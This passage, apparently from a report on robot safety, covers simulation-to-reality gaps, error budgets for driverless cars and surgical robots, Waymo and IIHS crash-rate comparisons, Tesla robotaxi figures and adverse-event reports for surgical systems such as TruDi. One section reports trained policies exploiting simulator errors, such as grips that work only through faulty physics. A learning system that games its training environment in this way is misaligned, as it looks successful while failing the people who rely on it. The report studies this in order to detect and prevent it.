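| Stacking, the paper's own method | 93.1% | 85.7% |
| Dexterous hand | over 95% | 62% |
| Retractor grasp, background removed from images | 94% | 90% |
| Retractor grasp, full images | 88% | 22% |
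| Humanoid, trained in simulation | 39% | 35% |
| Humanoid, trained on real demonstrations | 31% | 40% |

The tasks and robots differ too much for an average across them to be meaningful, but comparisons within each task are useful. Automatic randomisation made stacking slightly worse in simulation but better on the robot, so an engineer choosing by simulated score would have picked the wrong version.

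The retractor results are even clearer. Wang and colleagues removed most of the scene instead of randomising it, so the policy saw only the instrument. Leaving the background in lowered success by six percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot. *FetchMan* (2026) reports that swapping one image-processing network for another lowered a humanoid's success rate from 67% to 42% in simulation, but reduced it to zero on hardware for the full task of walking to an object and grasping it.

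Simulation can still be useful for comparing policies. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies on a low-cost arm and in a simulator carefully matched to it. The policies ranked the same in both, although the simulator overstated each one's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points. The humanoid trained on real demonstrations did better in reality than in simulation, so no fixed correction can convert simulated success rates into real ones. A small gap between simulated and real success also doesn't mean that a robot performs well. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five policies trained in simulation succeeded in a quarter of its 40 attempts on a real arm.

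### When a policy exploits the simulator

Reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour that works in the simulator, even if it works only because the simulator is wrong. If a gripper can lift a simulated cup by pushing a finger slightly into the cup's wall, training will favour that grip. *ConCent* (2026) tries to prevent this by extracting the sequence of contacts from one real demonstration and using it as the reference for training.

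Singh's results suggest that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. The recording used to train the simulators contained no falls, and the simulators almost never predicted one. Policies trained in these simulators fell or stood still when Singh moved them to a separate physics model. The failed policies had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than a working policy.

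Singh also made 18 adjusted copies of a simulator that did produce walking policies. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original over one and eight steps, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh does not know why. Training may have exploited the simulator's errors, since it searches for states in which nobody has measured them. The study covers one robot walking on flat ground, and its physics model is itself a simulation.

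Simulator faults can also make a policy look worse than it is. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such fault to the software that calculates collisions. After a policy had placed a can in a basket, the software wrongly registered the can as overlapping the basket's thin wall. It pushed the two apart within 4 milliseconds, and the can flew out at 22 m/s. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included this kind of fault. The fault did not cause all of those failures, since limiting the ejections in replays raised success only from 83.1% to 87.3%. But retraining the policy to avoid such failures would adapt it to a fault that doesn't occur with real baskets.

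### A pick, a drive and an operation

On real robots the six factors vary widely:

| Factor | Warehouse pick | Car in traffic | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually a damaged item | Up to death | Up to death |
| Reversibility | Usually a second try | None for serious injuries | Repair, sometimes partial |
| Exposure | Low if people cannot reach the arm | High on busy streets | Constant while the robot touches the patient |
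| Time before harm | Seconds, or no harm at all | Often a second or two | From an instant to days |
| Correction | Sensors and another attempt | Tracking, backup systems, other road users | The surgical team |
| Fallback | Stop | Depends on place and traffic | Usually a surgeon, if ready |

A warehouse arm that misses one pick in 20 can still be useful if it detects the miss and tries again. That error rate is tolerable only if people are kept away from the arm. When a worker reaches into the bin, the risk rises even if the error rate stays the same, because the severity of possible harm and the worker's exposure to it both increase.

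A car can't retry after hitting a pedestrian, and the faster it is moving, the less time it has to correct an error. Cruise's car had 0.78 seconds once the pedestrian was in its lane, enough for about eight decisions at ten a second. A correction that takes longer, such as a call to remote staff, comes too late.

The retractor experiment shows that a robot can grasp an instrument and still fail at a surgical task. In 50 attempts on a model of an abdomen, the robot grasped the retractor 45 times. In six of those, the tissue did not stay where the surgeon had positioned it once the surgeon let go. All 45 grasps would be successful picks in a warehouse, but only 39 succeeded at the surgical task.

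The effect was larger when Wang and colleagues left out the demonstrations of recovery from small disturbances. Successful grasps fell from 45 to 39 and handovers from 39 to 17. A small misalignment that barely affects holding an object can shift tissue enough to spoil the surgeon's view.

### When stopping is not safe

Engineers often treat stopping as the natural response to uncertainty. For a fenced warehouse arm, it usually is. Stopping loses a few picks and takes a worker's time to clear the fault, so a low threshold for stopping makes sense.

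A car that stops in a freeway lane can be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 65 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop, compared with 19 metres at 20 mph. If the stopped car is just beyond a bend, the driver may not see it from that far away. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer, but the car has to find the shoulder, check that it is clear and steer there, possibly with the same perception system that caused it to stop. In San Francisco, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

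A flying drone has even fewer options. It can hover if enough propellers work, but only until its battery runs low, and landing requires clear ground and a correct height estimate. Cutting the power is the worst way to stop. Without air resistance, a drone falling from 217 feet, as one of Amazon's did in Oregon, would hit the ground at about 130 km/h.

In surgery, the safe response can change within a single task. While the surgeon holds the retractor, the robot can stop. After the surgeon lets go, the robot has to keep holding the retractor in place, because releasing it would let the tissue close over the operating site. Once an instrument has cut a blood vessel, stopping prevents another cut but does not end the bleeding, so the fallback includes a surgeon who can take over within seconds.

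### One crash in 8.6 billion decisions

Turning an acceptable accident rate into a limit on component errors gives an error budget. Waymo uses a human benchmark, derived from police reports, of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of city streets where its cars drive. That is one crash per 4.8 million miles. At an average of 20 mph, this distance takes 240,000 hours, or about 27 years of driving without a break. At ten decisions a second, the car makes

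240,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 8.64 billion decisions

per serious-injury crash. If every wrong decision caused such a crash, a car would need to be wrong less than once in 8.6 billion decisions to beat the benchmark.

No perception network described here is that accurate. Waymo's cars still have a lower serious-injury crash rate than the benchmark, by the company's own count. This is because hardly any decision can cause a crash by itself. On an empty street, a steering command that is slightly wrong for a tenth of a second does no harm, and the next command can correct it.

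Counting encounters gives a more realistic error budget. Suppose the car has to respond to someone in its path once every ten miles, or 480,000 times in 4.8 million miles. Suppose also that backup software or the other person prevents a collision after 90% of the car's wrong responses, and that one in ten of the remaining collisions causes a serious injury. The car could then respond wrongly once in every 4,800 encounters and still match the benchmark. All three assumptions are invented, but they show how the same crash rate can correspond to very different requirements for the software.

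An error budget based on the average error rate can be misleading because it ignores whether errors cluster. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 10,000. If the misses are independent, ten in a row are practically impossible, and tracking software can bridge the single-frame gaps. If the misses come in blocks of ten, the average is the same, but at ten frames a second the detector misses pedestrians for a full second once every 100,000 frames, or once every 56 miles at 20 mph. Most of those seconds will pass with nobody in front of the car, but when someone is there, the gap is much harder for tracking software to bridge.

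Crashes with other causes also use up part of the budget, which leaves less for perception errors. The benchmark counts crashes regardless of fault, so it includes collisions that the car could not have prevented. It also includes crashes caused by bad fallbacks, such as stopping in traffic. A car that does this once every 1,000 miles stops 4,800 times in 4.8 million miles, and a serious injury from just one of those stops would use up the whole budget.

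### Seventeen steps in a row

Surgery suggests a budget per step. DOTmed counts 17 tasks in the gallbladder procedure that Kim, Chen and Hansen, in *SRT-H*, automated on organs outside the body. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the operation, the whole operation succeeds with probability p¹⁷. For 99% of operations to succeed,

p = 0.99^(1/17) = 0.9994

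so each step must succeed 99.94% of the time, or fail no more than about once in 1,700 attempts. A success rate of 99% per step would give only 84% for the operation, and 95% would give 42%.

Human surgeons don't meet this standard if every error counts. Tang and Cuschieri (2020), in *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis*, review a method for recording technical errors in operations, developed because complication statistics don't show how the errors happened. *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* applied it to videos of 106 human gallbladder operations in Mexico. Reviewers found 705 errors in 3,180 steps, an error rate of 22%. Surgeons still removed the whole gallbladder in 95% of cases and part of it in the rest. If errors were independent and any one of them made the operation fail, only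 about one 30-step operation in 1,800 would succeed. Most errors clearly did not ruin the operation, although some may have harmed patients.

Most of the errors were repeated or additional steps. Only 1% to 3% were errors of execution, or 0.2% to 0.7% of all steps. Even that rate is roughly four to eleven times the 0.06% that the simple budget allows.

The error budget doesn't account for the robot correcting its own mistakes. A robot that gets 95% of steps right at the first attempt could still complete 99% of operations if it noticed and repaired 98.8% of its failures. Kim and colleagues designed their system to recover this way, using a high-level planner that issues corrective instructions when the movements go wrong. But some errors, such as cutting the wrong duct, can't be undone. If the robot could always recover from errors in 15 of the 17 steps but never in the other two, it would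 need a 99.5% success rate on each of those two to complete 99% of operations, and it could make many small mistakes on the rest.

Errors cluster in surgery too. Suppose the average error rate is 1% per step, but all the errors fall in the most difficult tenth of operations, where the rate is 10%. Then 92% of operations have no error, compared with 84% if errors are spread evenly. But a patient in the difficult tenth has only a 17% chance of an error-free operation, so a good overall figure would not help a surgeon decide whether to use the robot on that patient.

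The 99% target also needs a definition of failure. One failure in 100 may be acceptable if it means that a surgeon takes over without consequences, but it is much harder to defend if it means an injury to the bile duct. *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports more than 60,000 laparoscopic gallbladder removals a year in the UK, and 1% of that is more than 600 patients.

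### The human rate as a standard

Both budgets start from an acceptable rate of harm, which has to be chosen rather than calculated. The human rate is an obvious choice because people already tolerate it. The main argument against a stricter standard is that delay also leads to injuries. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers have 210 serious-injury crashes per billion miles. A fleet that is only 10% safer would have 189. Keeping that fleet off the road until it is 90% safer means 21 more of these crashes for every billion miles that people drive in the meantime.

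This argument depends on which human drivers are the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so a car with a rate of 0.2 would be twice as dangerous as human drivers in Phoenix and about half as dangerous in San Francisco. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver could face more risk in a robotaxi that only matches the average than when driving themselves. The UN's comparison with a competent driver partly answers this objection, but that driver's crash rate is harder to measure.

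There are also reasons to require robots to fail less often than humans do. Unlike a patient who agrees to robotic surgery, a pedestrian does not choose to share the road with a driverless car. A fleet could reduce total injuries while injuring more people in some groups, such as children near school buses. A software flaw can affect thousands of cars until someone fixes it, whereas a human driver's lapse affects only one. Finally, early estimates of a robot's failure rate are uncertain, so a fleet that seems to match human drivers may be worse.

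Only some of these objections justify requiring a lower overall crash rate. Uncertainty justifies a margin, and the lack of consent is a reason to keep reducing risk after a robot reaches the human rate. If the robot changes who gets hurt, there should be separate limits for groups such as pedestrians and children. A known flaw that keeps recurring should be repaired, or the operational design domain narrowed, even if the fleet's average is excellent. The most defensible standard therefore requires the whole system to have a crash rate no higher than a competent human's and to meet these further duties. Requiring a much stricter average before any deployment would do less about recurring flaws and could prolong the use of a more dangerous alternative.

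A surgical robot should be compared with the team that would otherwise operate on that patient. A robot assistant that preserves the surgeon's positioning in 78% of handovers is presumably worse than a trained human assistant. It might still be acceptable in a supervised trial where the surgeon can take the retractor back immediately, but not in an operation where nobody has a free hand.

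## Failure rates of driverless cars

To find out whether driverless cars injure people less often than human drivers do, researchers need to compare rates. They must define which events count, measure exposure, such as miles driven, and choose a comparison group that drives in similar conditions.

Comparisons of crash rates depend heavily on which collisions are counted. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the vehicle collisions it reports to the US government, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police over such a bump, so comparing every Waymo collision with police records of human crashes would make Waymo's cars look far worse than they are.

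### What companies have to report

The main public source of crash reports is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. It applies to named companies and covers crashes on US public roads. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a crash is relevant if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

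Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, requires a tow truck or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. They report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck another vehicle or object. The monthly rules took effect in June 2025 and leave out many minor crashes in which someone else hits a stationary robotaxi, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

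A car can count as involved in a crash under this order even if it doesn't touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes so abruptly that two cars behind it collide, its operator may have to report the crash. The operator doesn't have to report a near miss, where the drivers behind stop in time. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) argues that requiring reports of near misses would increase the burden on companies.

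The order does not require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that 67 companies will report about 5,425 crashes of automated cars a year. If that number rose to 8,000, nobody could tell from the reports alone whether the cars had become more dangerous or there were just more of them. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects, and it can work well for that purpose because one detailed report may be enough to start an investigation. Calculating a crash rate, however, also requires mileage, which companies publish voluntarily.

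### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crash rates per million miles, regardless of fault, with the company's benchmark for human drivers. Serious injuries include deaths.

| Area | Million miles | Any injury, Waymo | Any injury, humans | Serious injury, Waymo | Serious injury, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
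| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The published percentages imply that driverless cars had about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. For crashes causing serious injuries, the implied numbers are three for driverless cars and 58 for human drivers.

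The count of three serious-injury crashes could easily have been one or six by chance. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with the exact Poisson method, which here gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the expected number were 8.8, three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by the miles driven gives 0.002 to 0.032 serious-injury crashes per million miles, which is 85% to 99% below the benchmark. For crashes with any injury, the interval is 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, or 79% to 85% below the benchmark. These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, but not for any mistakes in the benchmark.

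Waymo's record of zero serious-injury crashes is stronger evidence in some cities than in others. At the human rate, its cars would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, and the probability of having none by chance is well under one in 10,000. They would have had 3.6 in Austin, with a 3% chance of none, and 1.9 in Atlanta, with a 15% chance of none. The "100% reduction" on Waymo's page for Atlanta is therefore weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers there.

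Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, mainly because San Francisco's benchmark is 2.7 times as high. The estimated reduction therefore depends heavily on how Waymo builds the benchmark.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the company does not publish who was at fault in them.

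### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Across the US in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash rate as the benchmark would understate how often human drivers crash by about 40%.

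Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for where in each county its cars drive, because dense areas have more crashes. Suppose human drivers crash eight times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs. If people drive 20% of their miles downtown, their overall rate is 3.2. If robotaxis drive 70% of theirs downtown, the adjusted human rate is 6.2. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 4 would look worse than human drivers before the adjustment and better after it. The adjusted comparison is fairer because it covers driving in the same places.

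Waymo also corrects the human benchmark for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the injury benchmark is about 1/0.68, or 1.47, times the police figure. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The correction is a national average, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct its serious-injury benchmark for underreporting, which probably makes that comparison slightly too favourable to human drivers.

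Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not correct for some differences, including time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match the time of day. If its cars drive a larger share of their miles at night than people do, the human benchmark crash rate is too low.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not list untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it omits a kind of harm that robotaxis might cause more often than people do. For example, if a robotaxi stops unexpectedly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash is not counted.

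### A second count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, compared robotaxis with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using reports from 2021 to 2024. To account for the difference in reporting, IIHS removed robotaxi crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human figure.

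They first deleted hundreds of redundant records, then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or without the automation engaged, and cases with no real crash. These steps removed about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736 from all companies.

The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They counted 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of those, including 64 with no one at the wheel.

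Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles in that time, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. That was 68% below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 4.0. Given chance variation in the count of 64 crashes, the plausible range for the reduction is roughly 59% to 75%.

The result does not depend heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Waymo's cars would have had to be in about 200 reportable crashes to match human drivers, three times as many as the researchers found.

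IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, close to Waymo's figure of 82%. Results appear to differ by city. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate.

The Austin result comes from a small sample because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024. Its cars have since driven 21 million miles in the city, with an injury rate 84% below the company's benchmark. This evidence is much stronger, but it concerns a different outcome and comes from Waymo itself.

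In San Francisco, Waymo's 90% figure applies to crashes with injuries, whereas the 35% figure includes crashes that only damaged property. Robotaxis may well be better at avoiding serious collisions than minor ones. Their expensive sensors also make a light impact more likely to exceed the damage threshold for a police report. Waymo's adjustment for dense areas may explain part of the difference too. The safest reading is that Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is large for injuries and much smaller for crashes in general.

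### Fleets without a known mileage

IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. Its count includes 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, ten for Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company), and ten for the rest. Zoox's ten crashes would be a poor record over one million miles but a good one over ten million.

Tesla has released some mileage figures, but they are hard to match to its crashes. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the service from its launch in June 2025, when about a dozen cars carried human safety monitors. Fortune (2026) compares the 14 crashes with an estimated 800,000 miles of driving, which gives a rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles, more than four times the human rate of 4.0 that the IIHS study implies.

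This comparison is unfair to Tesla because its 14 crashes are those it had to report to NHTSA, while the human rate covers crashes reported to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS data, it would have had about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles. The true share is probably higher, because the reporting rules no longer include as many minor bumps. Depending on that share, Tesla's cars could have crashed anywhere from about as often as people to four times as often. The safety monitors may also have prevented some crashes.

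IIHS's method could narrow this range, but it requires a description of each crash. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. According to Fortune, Tesla withheld the narratives.

Tesla's later figures look better. In July 2026 it claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, but Tesla itself decided what was notable. By mid-October it claimed more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January without an injury, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which carries a notice that AI helped write it. If both figures count the same kind of driving, Tesla's cars drove nearly 90% of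 those miles in the three months to mid-October.

Tesla's record of zero injury crashes in 3.11 million miles is encouraging, because human drivers would have had about ten at Waymo's human benchmark rate for Austin. But that benchmark reflects the streets where Waymo drives, while AutoGuide describes Tesla's service as limited to low-speed streets and parking lots. AutoGuide calculates that the median speed before 43 reported robotaxi crashes was 1 mph. Tesla's figure also excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board. The distance is too short to assess serious injuries, because human drivers would also be expected to have fewer than one such crash over it.

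Tesla also publishes a rate, cited by Fortune, of one crash per 6.36 million miles for cars using its driver-assistance system. Those cars have a human in the driver's seat, so the rate cannot be used for driverless cars.

These rates do not apply to driverless trucks because the benchmarks cover passenger vehicles on city streets. NHTSA's order does not cover robotaxi fleets operating in China.

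### Disengagements

For years, California has required companies testing automated cars to report *disengagements*, which occur when the system gives up control because of a failure or when the test driver takes over for safety. Companies also report their test miles, so anyone can calculate each company's disengagement rate and rank the companies.

The ranking has little to do with safety, because how often a test driver takes over depends on the driver as well as the car. Suppose two companies test identical software for 100,000 miles each. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 100 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a collision seems likely, and they take over ten times. The second company appears ten times better, although its cars are no more capable and its tests are more dangerous.

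A company can also improve its rate by testing on empty suburban streets. The rate leaves out errors that nobody notices. If a car wrongly classifies a crossing as empty with high confidence, nothing prompts it to hand over control, and an inattentive driver may not intervene either.

Disengagements have no equivalent in human driving, so they cannot show whether a car drives better than a person. Once a company removes the test driver, there is nobody in the car to take over. Disengagements can still help engineers find faults, particularly if the engineers simulate what the car would have done without the intervention.

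### How far the Waymo figures can be trusted

Waymo collects the data, chooses the method and benefits from the result. It publishes the data behind its results for others to check, and its own researchers have described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. IIHS's similar finding on injuries is better evidence, although IIHS used Waymo's mileage and crash reports submitted by companies. Waymo also quotes the institute's chief research officer on its page under the heading of research partners. Waymo's cars would match the human injury rate only if they had driven less than a fifth of the distance claimed.

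Insurance claims provide another check, because people who suffer damage have a reason to file them. Waymo describes a study covering 25 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for those from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The second comparison is useful because newer cars have better safety equipment. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so this evidence is not fully independent either.

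Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but this can't account for most of the difference between their injury rate and the benchmark. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent than in the benchmark.

Remote staff give Waymo's cars information in unusual situations. Waymo responds to doubts about its cars' autonomy by citing an independent audit of this programme, but the audit does not show how many crashes the staff prevent. That number matters for judging the software alone, and for predicting what would happen if each remote worker had to help more cars. It hardly matters for estimating the risk to pedestrians, because the crash rate already includes any good or harm the staff do.

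The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too little on freeways. Its cars have entered closed freeway lanes, which is a reason not to assume they have the same advantage on freeways. Waymo's main cities also get little or no snow.

Waymo acknowledges that deaths are too rare to compare separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. It also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations only cover known human mistakes, so they cannot reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only a robotaxi would make.

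### Dangerous behaviour without a crash

Crash rates exclude failures that don't cause a crash. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, lists robotaxis that block bicycle lanes, obstruct emergency crews or pass stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles.

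A two-minute ambulance delay can kill a patient even if no vehicles collide. The death would not appear in Waymo's figures or in NHTSA's crash reports.

These failures, like the school bus violations in Austin, should be measured per encounter. A rate per mile would make them look negligible, because a car can drive for days without meeting a stopped school bus or an ambulance. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and block ambulances, so a fair comparison would require counting how often they do.

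### From crashes to component errors

A low crash rate is evidence about the whole service, including the networks, hand-written rules, sensors, remote staff and choice of streets. We cannot infer from it how often the learned components are wrong, because very different error rates can produce the same crash rate, as the error budget for driving showed.

Some injury crashes involve no error by the car, as when a driver rear-ends a robotaxi waiting at a light, and most perception errors probably lead to no crash. The number of crashes can therefore be higher or lower than the number of errors that matter.

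Crash rates are also slow to show the effect of a software change. Waymo combines all its releases in one figure, and more than 80% of its driverless miles date from after 2024. Its cars have had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million miles, an average of 0.7 per 27 million miles. If an update doubled that risk, the average would rise to 1.4, but there would still be a 25% chance of no such crashes in the next 27 million miles, and one or two would be hard to distinguish from chance.

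## Failures of surgical robots and AI-guided tools

Researchers can calculate an injury rate for driverless cars, but not yet for surgical robots that act by a learned policy. Those robots have so far operated on animals, animal organs and artificial models, so the evidence about them comes from small trials. The published counts of harm in robotic surgery mostly concern machines that a surgeon controls by hand. A smaller group of reports concerns tools in which a learned component informs the surgeon, for example by labelling the anatomy on a screen.

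### Levels of autonomy

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, found 49 surgical robots with clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2015 and 2023. They sorted them into five levels:

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
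| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

The da Vinci robot is at level 1. A surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and the instruments inside the patient copy the movements. TSolution One, at level 3, plans how to shape a patient's bone for an artificial joint and then mills it while the surgeon watches.

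A robot's autonomy level does not indicate whether it has learned components. Only two of the 49 systems had machine-learning features in their FDA documents, limited to tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements. Makers advertised such features for three more. TSolution One had none in its FDA documents or advertising. It follows a plan that the surgeon can check beforehand, and it works on bone, which keeps its shape, so its autonomy is much easier to verify than a learned policy's.

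Level numbers also vary between scales. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, places bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 of a different scale, although both run programmed sequences under supervision.

### Robots under a surgeon's control

The FDA keeps a public database, called MAUDE, of reported problems with medical devices. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file reports, and doctors and patients can file them voluntarily.

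The best-known analysis of these reports for robotic surgery, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), is now old. It used software to extract information from reports filed between 2000 and 2013. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, gives its main results. There were 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, over about 1.75 million procedures. From 2007 on, the average was 83.4 injuries or deaths per 100,000 procedures.

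Robotic surgery has since grown greatly. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. More recent MAUDE studies tend to cover one kind of operation. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. The reports describe 546 events, 304 of them hardware failures during the operation. These counts do not give a rate without the number of operations.

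None of this predicts how well a learned policy would operate, because under manual control the surgeon perceives, decides, and corrects the instrument's movements as they happen. The most common specific failures in the older data were physical. Pieces of burnt or broken instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of reports, and electrical arcing occurred in 10.5%. System or software errors made up 5.0% of reports, or about 530, and that software mainly relayed a surgeon's movements.

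The database also likely omits the mistakes that matter most for learned control. If a surgeon mistakes one duct for another and cuts it with a working robot, the device has not malfunctioned, so the error may never be reported. A learned policy could make the same mistake, which would then be a device failure.

The hardware figures matter for robots that run a learned policy with the same instruments, because a clip applier can break whether a surgeon or a policy controls it. In 7.3% of the reported events, the surgical team switched to a non-robotic technique, so a robot running a learned policy would still need a team nearby that could do this.

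### TruDi before and after machine learning

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, but does not move the instruments. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

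If these accounts are accurate, the system displayed a wrong position, which looks the same on the screen as a correct one. A lawyer for one of the stroke patients told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he did not know he was near the carotid artery. Reuters could not review those records.

The companies dispute that TruDi caused the injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal connection. Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, and Acclarent denies their allegations. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence about the device than cases from different surgeons would be.

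It is also unclear how the learned component could have caused a wrong position. Acclarent described the machine learning as identifying parts of the anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. That description does not include tracking the instrument. A wrong anatomical label could still make a correctly tracked instrument appear a safe distance from an artery, but a fault in ordinary tracking software could mislead the surgeon in much the same way.

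The increase in reports looks dramatic, from about 2.7 a year to about 25. However, the number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

The roughly ninefold rise in reports about TruDi could have happened without the system getting any worse, if surgeons used it three times as often and people reported three times as large a share of its problems. If use and reporting stayed the same, the problem rate must have risen about ninefold. Reuters gives no figures for use or for the share of problems reported, and notes that FDA reports may be incomplete and are not meant to establish causes.

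The reports are still a good reason to investigate, especially because so many describe the same kind of error. Investigators could compare the number of problems per operation under the old and new software. If the system kept recordings, they could also run the same cases through both versions and check the displayed positions against the true ones.

### Recalls of AI devices

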